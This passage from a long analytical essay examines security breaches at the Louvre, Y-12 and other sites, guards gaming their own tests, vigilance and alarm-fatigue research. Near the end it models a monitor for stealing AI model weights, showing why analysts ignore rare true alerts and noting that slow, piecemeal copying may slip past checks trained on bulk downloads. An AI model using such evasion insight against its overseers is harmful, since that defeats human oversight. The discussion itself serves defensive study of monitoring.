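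A stronger door might have delayed the thieves for longer. Its glass lasted a few seconds, while the tougher glass of the display cases withstood the same tools for about two minutes. In 2018 the jeweller Van Cleef & Arpels had audited the gallery for the museum and recommended equally strong glass for both, along with infrared beams and a dedicated camera on the balcony. The museum improved the cases properly but the windows only partly, because different departments were responsible for them. It had removed a metal grille from the door in 2003 and decided around 2018 not to put it back, on the grounds that firefighters needed the access. Nobody had asked the firefighters, who later told the inspectors that a grille with an automatic release would have been acceptable.

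The parliamentary inquiry's report, by Portier and Corbière (2026), in *La protection du patrimoine national et la sécurisation des musées*, observes that the jeweller's audit had described the method the thieves went on to use. It was far from the only warning:

- France's cybersecurity agency had broken into the museum's alarm, camera and access systems from ordinary office computers, and found that one password was "LOUVRE", according to a written question to the Assemblée nationale.
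- A national security institute warned in 2017 that the museum could no longer ignore the possibility of a damaging attack.
- The Paris police delivered a security report on 29 August 2025, seven weeks before the theft, according to the member of parliament Emmanuel Grégoire, in *Situation du musée du Louvre à Paris*.

Corbin told the Assemblée nationale that the jeweller's audit was so confidential that hardly anyone seemed to have had a copy. Laurence des Cars, the museum's president from 2021, had not known about the 2017 audit either. The inspectors got that audit from her predecessor, and the museum took two days to find its own copy. In the museum's risk register, intrusion scored 8 out of 64, in the green zone, down from 12 a year earlier.

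The Louvre had a plan to replace its old equipment. It began work on the plan in 2017 and expected to finish in 2033. Portier and Corbière cite an internal document from July 2024 recording that the museum was refusing requests to replace obsolete cameras and alarms because the plan would deal with them. By then the plan was about two years late. Des Cars denied the delay and said the version she inherited had left out cameras around the outside of the building. That is a reasonable objection, but as the inspectors pointed out, the museum could have installed some cameras while it revised the plan. Des Cars has since resigned, CNews reports.

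The gallery staff got visitors to safety, as their employer had taught them to do. For ten years French museums had trained mainly for terrorist attacks. In 2024 only 3% of the Louvre's reception and surveillance staff had training for theft or intrusion.

### The answers side by side

| | Minot, 2007 | Pelindaba, 2007 | White House, 2014 | Louvre, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning? | Yes, but only about declining attention in general | Yes, a break-in two years before | Yes, a shooting in 2011 | Yes, including an audit that described the method |
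| Did detection work? | Not at Minot; a crew at Barksdale found the warheads | Unknown | Yes, immediately | Yes, though nobody was watching the outdoor camera |
| Did anyone act? | Only at Barksdale | Yes, two emergency staff, after the gunmen reached them | Yes, but several key officers learned too late | Yes, but without telling police where the thieves got in |
| Routine workaround? | Yes: overlapping tasks, paper signs, no signatures | Unknown | Yes: alarm boxes that made no sound | Yes: repairs postponed until the big plan |
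| Who could fix it? | The Air Force, but nobody above the wing was focused on it | The state company that runs the site | The Secret Service, though it shares control of the fence and bushes | The museum's president, with security split among about five departments |

The rows look alike, and they look like Y-12. It is tempting to conclude that ignored warnings, tolerated workarounds and scattered responsibility cause breaches.

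### Why the likeness proves less than it seems to

As at Y-12, the investigators mostly had no unharmed sites for comparison. To show that a weakness matters, they would have to find it more often at breached sites than at others:

P(weakness | breach) > P(weakness | no breach)

Inquiries rarely have figures for institutions that were not breached, but some exist for museums. Portier and Corbière cite a 2024 security survey of 616 French museums, in which only 54% had video surveillance and only 23% had an emergency and risk-prevention plan. Nearly all of them presumably got through the year without a serious theft. Since 46% had no cameras, thieves who robbed ten of these museums at random would be expected to hit four or five without them. An inquiry that found no cameras at five of ten robbed museums would therefore not show that lacking cameras made theft more likely. The Louvre had cameras,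 and its jewels were probably what distinguished it from museums that were not robbed.

Minot has the same problem on a smaller scale. Other crews were just as confused about the rules, but their weapons were not mistakenly flown to Louisiana. The shortcuts had been in use for some time without any known incident, until the work documents were not updated after a change to the plan. It is also unclear whether the signature rule explains the better record of the land-based missile force. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, a later Pentagon panel, notes that the military mistakenly sent parts of such missiles to Taiwan in 2006, though the comparison is not exact because the parts did not include warheads.

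Some of the inquiries' judgements also rely on hindsight. Corbin told the Assemblée nationale that des Cars should have speeded up the security plan in 2022, "given" the theft and everything the inspectors now knew. Alexis Corbière, one of the two members of parliament leading the inquiry, rightly asked how many confidential reports like the jeweller's reach a Louvre president each year. Ignoring one such report is more forgivable if there are fifteen than if it is the only one. Corbin answered that the Apollo Gallery project was exceptional, but he gave no number. The Secret Service, which had looked into Gonzalez before he climbed the fence, has not published how many others it looked into who never climbed one.

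An inquiry's instructions can also shape its findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* argues that the later Pentagon panel drifted from explaining the incident into promoting nuclear weapons, partly because the defence secretary had also asked it to bolster confidence in the deterrent. That is a fair reason to discount the panel's more sweeping claims about a neglected mission, but not the list of skipped checks.

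Secrecy probably makes human error look more important in public accounts than it was. Governments have good reason to hide technical weaknesses, which an attacker could use, and less reason to hide human lapses, such as a dog handler being on the phone. The public version of the White House report has blacked-out passages about alarms and radios, and the Y-12 report does not describe the equipment that failed unnoticed.

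### Which conclusions survive

The timelines are the part of these inquiries least affected by hindsight, because they rest on alarm logs, camera footage and phone records. They show that detection worked within seconds at the White House and the Louvre, but that time was then lost in getting the right information to the people who needed it. Y-12 is a third example, though three cases cannot show how common this problem is.

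The Minot findings are also sound as proof that four groups in succession can each fail to look inside six nuclear missiles. The crew at Barksdale is the closest to a control group in any of these inquiries, since it handled the same missiles on the same day and found the warheads. The public report does not explain why that crew followed the rules when the others had not.

A claim about a cause is stronger when one can trace the cause's effect through the timeline. The alarm box at the White House was silent, and the officer at the doors was moments from locking them, so a few seconds' notice would very likely have kept Gonzalez out. The effect of the weak glass at the Louvre can also be traced, if Corbin's 30 seconds are about right. The inspectors themselves said that the effect of understaffing at the White House could not be. Nor can one trace the effect of the falling prestige of nuclear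 work in the Air Force or the Louvre's preference for grand projects. These conditions may well matter, but they were present on thousands of days when nothing happened.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. Almost any large institution has received some, so the existence of a warning means little. The jeweller's audit is different because it identified the windows and the method, and because we can trace how it got lost. It was too secret to circulate, the leadership changed, and no single person was responsible for security. Almost no evidence survives from Pelindaba beyond the fact that armed men got in and stayed for some time.

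Finding out how often guards miss things at sites that have had no incidents requires testing them there, preferably without warning.

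## What tests and whistleblowers reveal about guards

Covert tests come closest to showing what guards do on an ordinary day, because the guards do not know about the test. For example, an auditor might carry a hidden weapon to a checkpoint to see whether the guards find it. The method suits airports better than nuclear sites, because an armed guard at a nuclear site might shoot the auditor.

The usual alternative for armed guards is an announced mock attack. The guards are awake and expecting trouble, so the exercise can show whether an alert force is quick, skilled and well placed enough to win, but not whether the same guards would notice attackers at four in the morning after a quiet month.

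A written examination measures only whether guards know the rules, but that can still be useful. At Y-12, guard officials wrongly believed that officers could check an alarm with a swivelling camera, and an examination can catch that sort of mistake. It would probably not have caught the officer there who silenced an alarm without looking outside, since that officer presumably knew the rule.

### Contraband at airport checkpoints

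In 2015, auditors from the inspector general's office at the US Department of Homeland Security tried to get weapons and other contraband past airport screeners. The Washington Times (2015) reported that they succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The department offered an explanation for the failures, but Inspector General John Roth undercut it by telling senators that the testers were ordinary auditors.

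Although the sample was small, if the seventy attempts were independent and typical, the true miss rate was very probably between 88% and 99%. Roth (2015) later testified that the results were consistent across every airport.

Roth said that the tests covered the whole checkpoint, and that equipment, procedures and human error all contributed to the misses. The miss rate therefore does not measure inattention alone, since it also counts any object the scanner could not detect.

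The public accounts of later tests give no miss rates, so nobody outside government can tell from them whether the screeners had improved. In September 2015 The Washington Times reported "disappointing and troubling" results from eight airports, which may have come from the same series of tests. International Airport Review reports that a classified briefing after a further round of tests left members of Congress disturbed, and that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had eight recommendations to carry out.

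According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, the TSA's own covert tests had already produced results similar to those of 2015. The agency still had not fixed the weakness.

### Mock attacks at nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, stages mock attacks at each one every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the 2025 exercises. Inspectors walked around the site, studied where the guards would stand and rehearsed attacks on a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios aimed at the plant's weak points, with advice from special forces soldiers. A mock attacking team used simulated weapons and explosives to try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.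 A second team of guards defended against the mock attack while the plant's normal shift kept guarding the real site.

The NRC ran 33 exercises in 2025, including some at a fuel facility, and rated 30 of them effective. In another, the attackers destroyed some of their targets but not a complete set. The other two were ineffective, meaning the guards did not carry out their defence plan effectively. Since 2018, between zero and two exercises a year have been ineffective.

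The NRC gave each of those ineffective exercises its lowest-grade finding, "very low" security significance. That is odd, because the NRC calls the exercises the most realistic evaluation possible short of an actual attack.

Results in the 1990s were far worse. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) writes that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit that has long pressed for tighter nuclear security, but he accepts that the plants have improved significantly since then. The size of the improvement is less clear, because scores also rise when plants learn the testers' usual tactics or when the tests get easier.

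### Leaked tests at Y-12

On 26 June 2003, guards at Y-12 defended the site in a mock attack with four scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The government's site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that someone had let two guards watch simulations of a test's four attacks the day before they took part in it. Both denied that this had affected what they did, but when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. The guards won all four, which does not prove that the leak decided the outcome, because the simulations may have underestimated them. The inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

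Several current and former guards described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the mock attackers would target, and guards had parked trucks in advance to use as barricades. One guard would also follow the attackers while they toured the site to prepare. According to these accounts, some guards had kept the laser equipment from registering hits on them by removing its batteries or smearing its sensors with mud or Vaseline.

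The inspectors found these accounts compelling but had no documents to support them. Two employees of Wackenhut, the guard company, denied passing on secrets, but a company official admitted that armed guards who would not normally have been available had stood by to join past exercises. Wackenhut also helped to plan the tests its own guards took, and its fee depended partly on its performance. In a separate inspection, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that some Oak Ridge guards had signed attendance sheets for training they never received.

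Wackenhut, by then trading as WSI Oak Ridge, was still guarding Y-12 when the protesters broke in nine years later. A month after the break-in, late on 29 August 2012, a federal inspector riding in a guard's patrol car found a copy of a test, with the answers, that guards were due to take the next day.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) traced how a security test reached the guards. Federal inspectors had emailed the test to B&W, the company that ran the plant, to check its accuracy. B&W forwarded it to a manager at WSI, who sent it to two officers. One of them mentioned it at a daily meeting and emailed it to the shift captains as a study aid. The captains passed it to lieutenants, one of whom made copies for the guards.

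Oak Ridge Today reports that the document was headed "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". WSI supervisors said they had not noticed the heading, but the inspectors did not believe them. One officer had also warned in an email that guards should not have the questions in hand during an audit. He told the inspectors he meant only that the material was sensitive. The inspectors had no direct evidence of an intent to cheat, but they doubted the denials.

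B&W received the test partly because federal officials at many sites did not know enough about guarding to check the questions. A senior B&W official said he had handled test material similarly at another site. In a letter that the DOE Office of Inspector General published, B&W later clarified that he had shared the material with guard managers, not ordinary guards. The inspectors still thought that tests might have leaked undetected at other sites.

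Both leaks at Y-12 were discovered by luck. In 2003 the simulations happened to predict that the guards would lose, and in 2012 an inspector happened to get into the car that held the leaked material. The manager would have had no reason to be suspicious in 2003 if the guards, having seen the scenarios, had won only the fights they were expected to win.

### Letting plants test themselves

This history bears on a decision the NRC made in April 2026. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), plants can now play a larger part in writing the scenarios for their own mock attacks. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will stop running the attacks and only observe one that each plant runs itself.

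NRC staff had argued for some of these changes in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). They wrote that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over scenarios, and that simulations and time-outs could distort the results. They also planned to use an industry-developed scoring system to limit how many capabilities the attackers could combine, and they planned to stop acting out some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. The NRC says it keeps the power to review and approve scenarios, and that the new process makes better use of the plants' resources.

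Lyman objects that the industry first proposed running its own tests in the late 1990s, after that decade's embarrassing results. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests at the time, called the idea "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Lyman also points out that the NRC's staff had not offered the commissioners the option of only observing. The staff did list a possible loss of independence as a drawback of letting plants write scenarios, but described it as a problem of perception.

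The staff are right that a plant learns more from a mock attack if it isn't mainly trying to avoid a bad grade. But the Y-12 guards who allegedly tampered with their laser equipment worked for a company that helped plan its own tests, so the danger isn't only a matter of perception. The staff also expect the annual report to Congress to stop classifying exercises by outcome, which will make it harder to tell whether standards are slipping.

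### The sleeping guards of Peach Bottom

A mock attack would probably not have revealed that guards were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that Exelon owned and Wackenhut guarded. Kerry Beal, one of the guards, told his supervisor about the sleeping in February 2007, according to the Project on Government Oversight's *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations*.

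In March a former Wackenhut security manager wrote to the NRC on behalf of guards who were afraid to complain. The letter said that guards were exhausted from overtime and 12-hour shifts, and were taking naps of 10 to 15 minutes or longer. When supervisors radioed to check on them, colleagues woke the sleepers so they could answer. The manager suggested hidden observation, including cameras in the guard towers and in the "ready room", where guards off patrol could read or eat but had to be ready to respond. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later examined what happened to his letter.

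The NRC's regional office asked Exelon to look into the claims, but did not mention the colleagues who woke the sleepers or the suggestion to watch the ready room. Two Exelon investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team that Beal was filming. They never visited the ready room. Exelon reported that it could not substantiate the claims and listed its safeguards, which included radio checks. The NRC phoned to ask how often the checks happened, and closed the case in August. Its inspectors had spent most of a week inspecting security at Peach Bottom in the spring, but had not looked into the letter's claims.

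Beal had meanwhile filmed ten guards from one team on four occasions between March and August, during day and night shifts. On 10 September a reporter from WCBS television told the NRC that he had a video of inattentive guards. He gave fewer details than the letter had, but regional officials met twice that day and treated the matter as potentially significant. After seeing the video on 20 September, they sent a special inspection team, which confirmed what the video showed. The ready room had been locked, and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside.

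Exelon dismissed Wackenhut and took guarding in-house, but did not keep Beal. The Washington Examiner's *Peach Bottom whistle-blower fired* quotes a letter telling him that he "did not meet the selection criteria". The CBS correspondent Sharyl Attkisson reported in *Asleep On The Job* that the NRC also appeared to be investigating him for filming security matters. His treatment is unlikely to have encouraged other guards to come forward.

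The NRC disagreed with its inspector general about how badly it had handled the letter. The NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) concluded that staff had followed the correct process for two of the letter's three concerns. On the third, that Exelon's managers knew about the sleeping, the review concluded that staff should have examined the company's answer more thoroughly. But the NRC doubted that doing more would have uncovered the sleeping any sooner.

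The inspector general found that the regional office should not have asked Exelon to investigate complaints about its own management, and had barely checked the company's answer. Dale Klein, the NRC's chairman, said, "The NRC missed it and the plant missed it," according to the Daily Record/Sunday News' *Agency missed sleeping guards* (2008).

The staff's defence is partly right. More interviews in the spring would probably have achieved little, since guards denied knowing about any sleeping even when the special inspection team interviewed them after the video had come out. But the letter had also suggested cameras, and a camera later exposed the sleeping.

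Earlier complaints about sleeping guards had also come to nothing, and one NRC engineer asked how many times the agency should review the same unsubstantiated allegations. That depends on how likely each review was to catch anyone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that guards are sleeping, and that an investigation would catch them one time in ten. If it finds nothing, the chance that they are sleeping falls only to

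(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%.

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but NRC staff thought that nobody could reach a guard tower without alerting the guard inside. They thought random radio checks were the only practical way to catch a sleeping guard, and the letter had explained how guards got around those checks.

The video covers one team in one room, and none of the guards in it was assigned to a post at the time, so it doesn't show how common sleeping was. Attkisson reports that NRC investigators also confirmed sleeping at Turkey Point, a Florida plant guarded by Wackenhut, where some guards acted as lookouts for the others. After Peach Bottom, the NRC (2007) had its resident inspectors make random, unannounced visits to guard posts at all plants, including on weekends. These visits improve on radio checks, but a lookout can defeat them too.

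### Handing keys to a stranger

None of these tests had a control group, so they could reveal failures but not show what would prevent them. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands ran a covert test with a control group. A stranger visited employees in their offices, introduced a problem, offered a solution and then asked for the office key. *Physical location of smart key activators* describes the script the stranger followed. Some employees had earlier received information about how such tricks work and how to resist them.

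*The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée and colleagues, 2015) reports that 62.5% of employees without this training handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had received it. In the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), Bullée said that people often gave the stranger more than was asked for, handing over a whole bunch of keys that included those to their home and car.

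Training therefore cut the failure rate by about two-fifths, but more than a third of trained employees still gave a stranger their keys. The benefit disappeared when more time passed between the training and the visit, according to Bullée's summary in CREST's *Psychological manipulation*. An organisation that trains its staff once a year and tests them the following week would overestimate how well the training works over the rest of the year.

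The researchers also tested whether an appearance of authority made people more likely to comply, and found no significant effect. Authority may matter little when most people say yes to anyone, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The result is weak evidence of how staff treat a real boss, whom they know and who can affect their careers. The employees were also not guards, and a university office needs much less protection than a uranium vault.

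### Scores and real intruders

Real attacks on guarded sites are too rare for anyone to check directly how well test scores predict performance against real intruders. The prediction has to rest on how closely the test resembled an attack. This makes failures more informative than passes, because a plant that loses to attackers it was expecting would probably also lose to equally capable attackers it was not expecting, whereas a win shows only that the guards can succeed when they are ready.

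The 2025 results illustrate the difference. Guards defended their sites effectively in 30 of 33 exercises, or 91%. Suppose that on an ordinary night they notice and believe the first alarm only half as often as they do during an exercise. If everything else stays the same, their chance of stopping a real attack of the same kind is

0.91 × 0.5 ≈ 45%.

The figure of one half is a guess. A covert test could replace it with a measurement at little risk, by setting off an unannounced alarm and timing how long someone takes to look. The NRC's published results include no such test, so they don't show how much attention guards lose over months of quiet nights and false alarms. Psychologists have studied that loss in the laboratory, where they can control how often an alarm is real.

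## Experiments on attention and false alarms

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. Although they were extensively trained and highly motivated, they missed more submarines the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter about tank crews, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. His first results, published in 1948, began the laboratory study of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens.

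### Mackworth's clock

Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step a second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred steps, and the watchers had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

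Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low. Shalev calls the decline drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10%, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes. If guards are similar, most of the decline in a guard's attention over a 12-hour shift happens in the first hour.

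A half-hour break restored performance completely. Mackworth tried two other ways of keeping people alert. One group waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their performance improved sharply. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) credit the interruption for the first group's improvement and say that urging people to pay attention did nothing. This is discouraging for security briefings that tell staff the threat is serious, since Mackworth told the second group roughly the same thing.

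### Failing to see and declining to report

A person who misses a signal may not have noticed it, or may have noticed something and decided it was nothing. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone can tell signals from everything else:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The other quantity, the criterion, is how much evidence the person requires before reporting anything.

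Suppose a guard starts the night by reporting 90% of real signals and 5% of harmless events. An hour later he reports 73% of real signals and 1% of harmless events. His d′ is about 2.9 both times, so he can still tell the two apart equally well, but he now needs stronger evidence before he reports something.

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes. As Klein and Feltmate recount, two teams published opposite answers that year. Reviews in the 1970s favoured a stricter criterion as the explanation, but a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of them. Researchers have recently challenged that finding, partly because people in many of these studies raise very few false alarms, which makes sensitivity (d′) hard to estimate.

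People may also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for common or rare targets, and attributed most misses of the rare ones to mind wandering.

The answer affects what a guarded site should do. A rest or an interruption may help someone whose mind has wandered, but is less likely to help someone who has learned, correctly, that almost nothing on the screen is a real threat.

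### Rare targets

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they search one picture at a time with no time limit. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) demonstrated this with simulated baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the review of earlier work in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner. Another is that they get used to pressing the "nothing there" button, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) says accounts for the effect in some circumstances.

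Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to HealthManagement.org's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed a much smaller share. This is unusually good evidence because the images stayed the same while the cases around them changed. However, the radiologists in the second session knew they were in a study, which may have helped them.

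People appear to miss more targets as the targets get rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) did not find it even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. A thief walking through an empty, well-lit corridor may therefore be hard to miss however rare thieves are, but guards might still miss one who looks like a maintenance worker.

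### Answering alarms as often as they are true

An alarm should help with all of this by signaling when to look, but only if the guard believes it. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms after many have proved false or unimportant.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people responded to alarms when the share of true alarms varied. About 90% of the participants matched their response rate to that share, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to either all of the alarms or none.

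Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they turn out to be real, is usually a poor compromise. If a quarter of the alarms are real and someone answers a random quarter of them, three-quarters of the real ones go unanswered on average. When the alarms all look alike, the person should answer all of them if a one-in-four chance of trouble is worth a check, and none if it isn't.

People may behave this way partly because they have other work to do. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while a cockpit display warned them about other aircraft. As false alerts increased, the pilots complied with the warnings less, which immediately helped them do better at the flying task.

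### One real alert in 400,000

Suppose an AI company has a monitor that checks a million data transfers a day for signs that someone is stealing model weights. It wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless transfers, which is 1,000 alerts a day, or 365,000 a year. One real attempt happens each year, and the monitor has a 90% chance of flagging it. The chance that any given alert is real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 365,000) ≈ 1 in 400,000.

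The monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless transfers and 90% of thefts, but nearly all of its alerts are false because theft is so rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that this can happen even with very sensitive detectors set to very strict thresholds.

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day. With fewer, analysts have to skip some alerts, and skipping any one alert is reasonable because the chance that it is the theft is tiny. An analyst who checked 48 alerts a shift, 220 shifts a year, would expect to see one real theft in nearly 40 years. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would therefore probably retire without having missed a theft.

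But if everyone does this, the company's chance of catching the theft falls from 90% to zero. Each of the 365,000 decisions carries so little of the risk that none feels dangerous, and almost nobody ever finds out that a decision was wrong.

The company's interests also differ from the analyst's. If a theft would cost $100 million, skipping one alert costs the company about $250 on average, while checking it might cost $10 in staff time. On these invented figures, the company should pay about $3.7 million a year to have every alert checked. But that assumes the analyst would recognise the alert for a real theft, which the research on rare targets gives good reason to doubt.

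Cutting false flags a hundredfold leaves ten alerts a day, which one person can check in under two hours. About 1 in 4,000 of them (0.025%) is real. The analyst has much less work but still has reason to expect each alert to be false. The rate of real alerts is far below the 0.15% at which the game players missed nearly three-quarters of the illegal items. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless transfer in 400 million.

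### Nurses and security analysts

Hospitals have studied alarm fatigue more than anyone else, because intensive care units are full of alarms. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026) cites estimates that 85% to 99% of these alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that staff may hear as many as 1,000 in a shift. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% were false. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, because a valid alarm can still be clinically insignificant. For example, a patient's oxygen level can drop and then recover within seconds, without anyone needing to act.

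Nurses leave many alarms without a proper response. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counted a response as effective if a nurse checked the alarm, worked out what it meant, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Nurses did this for 38.9% of alarms before the hospital introduced a manual on alarms and 46.9% afterwards. The remaining responses included silencing an alarm without investigating it, as an officer at Y-12 did. Some of those alarms were surely unimportant, so the figures don't show how many patients were at risk. However, *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths.

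The closest match to the data monitor is a security operations centre, where analysts sort through an organisation's computer security alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, describes how analysts with too many alerts write rules that suppress whole categories, or skim for those that the software rates as severe. A careful attacker can exploit either habit to avoid notice. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach at the American retailer Target, where the security software had raised alerts that were lost among the others.

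In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) observed such judgements during a 14-month study at a large university's security centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The team also built an AI assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports, and examined 108 cases in which other analysts used it. The assistant labelled 40 of the alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same sign of a tunnelling service, which lets outsiders reach a device inside a network. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, knowledge that Banstola and colleagues describe as "a base rate that lives in the analyst's head".

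The analysts were probably right in most, if not all, of these cases. But a thief using the same service would have set off the same alert, and the analysts' experience would have led them to close it. The study had no independent check of whether the analysts were right, so its results don't show whether this ever happened.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which security staff complained more about managers who cared too much about metrics than about false alarms. The two problems can occur together, for example when a manager counts closed alerts and so rewards the analysts who close them fastest.

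### Controllers who kept responding

Air traffic controllers seem to be an exception. When two aircraft are on course to come too close together, the controller's computer issues a conflict alert. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records to examine 497 of these alerts at five American facilities and found that 47% were false. Yet at facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and aircraft came too close together no more often.

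This is partly because controllers often acted before the alert came. They were already watching the aircraft on radar and could spot a conflict without the alert. By contrast, a guard responding to a fence alarm usually has no other sign of an intruder, and an analyst who gets an alert about a data transfer has probably not seen the transfer before.

About half of the alerts were also true, a far higher rate than most guards or analysts ever see. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gave a less favourable estimate, that 62% of conflict alerts at similar facilities were nuisances, but that still leaves more than one in three useful. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

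So experienced people can keep responding despite many false alarms if they have another way to see what is happening and the alarms are right reasonably often. This gives guarded sites a reason to fix broken cameras quickly, because a guard who can see the fence at once needs to trust the alarm much less.

### Planted targets

If people miss targets because they are rare, one solution is to add fake ones. Airports in many countries do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test.

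In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. Each block included 250 real images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 test images, with feedback after each, improved detection of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. Scattering the test images throughout the block worked about as well as grouping them in the middle.

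In further experiments, people searched for both Ts and Os, and the tests helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets work by making that kind of target seem more common, so they have to closely resemble real targets. A company that plants only fake bulk downloads may train its analysts to overlook somebody who copies the weights slowly, in small pieces.

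Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect. The only one that worked was giving searchers short periods of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people check each image. Most of the alternatives have done worse, though. Becker and colleagues list failures, including filming the searchers, making them wait before answering, and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at.

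Regardless of any of this, a company can also use planted targets as small covert tests to measure how often its analysts miss things on an ordinary day.

Fake thefts work best when there are few false alerts. A company with 1,000 false alerts a day would need about 110 fake thefts a day for them to make up a tenth of its alerts. With ten false alerts a day, it would need about one.

### Shorter watches

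The evidence for breaks is old but fairly consistent. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment, later than Mackworth's, in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A site could rotate its alarm operators between the screens and other duties every half-hour, which would cost little if the other duties need doing anyway. Each handover would need some care, because guards at Y-12 were already starting shifts without knowing which equipment was broken.

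Rest does nothing about false alarms, however. A fresh operator who has seen 10,000 of them still expects the next to be false.

### Graded alarms

A system can rank alerts so that people check the most suspicious first. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on eight sets of computer security alerts. Its method scores an alert higher if its type is severe or rare, if it does not recur at regular intervals, or if the same machine has set off many alerts or several different kinds of alert within a short time.

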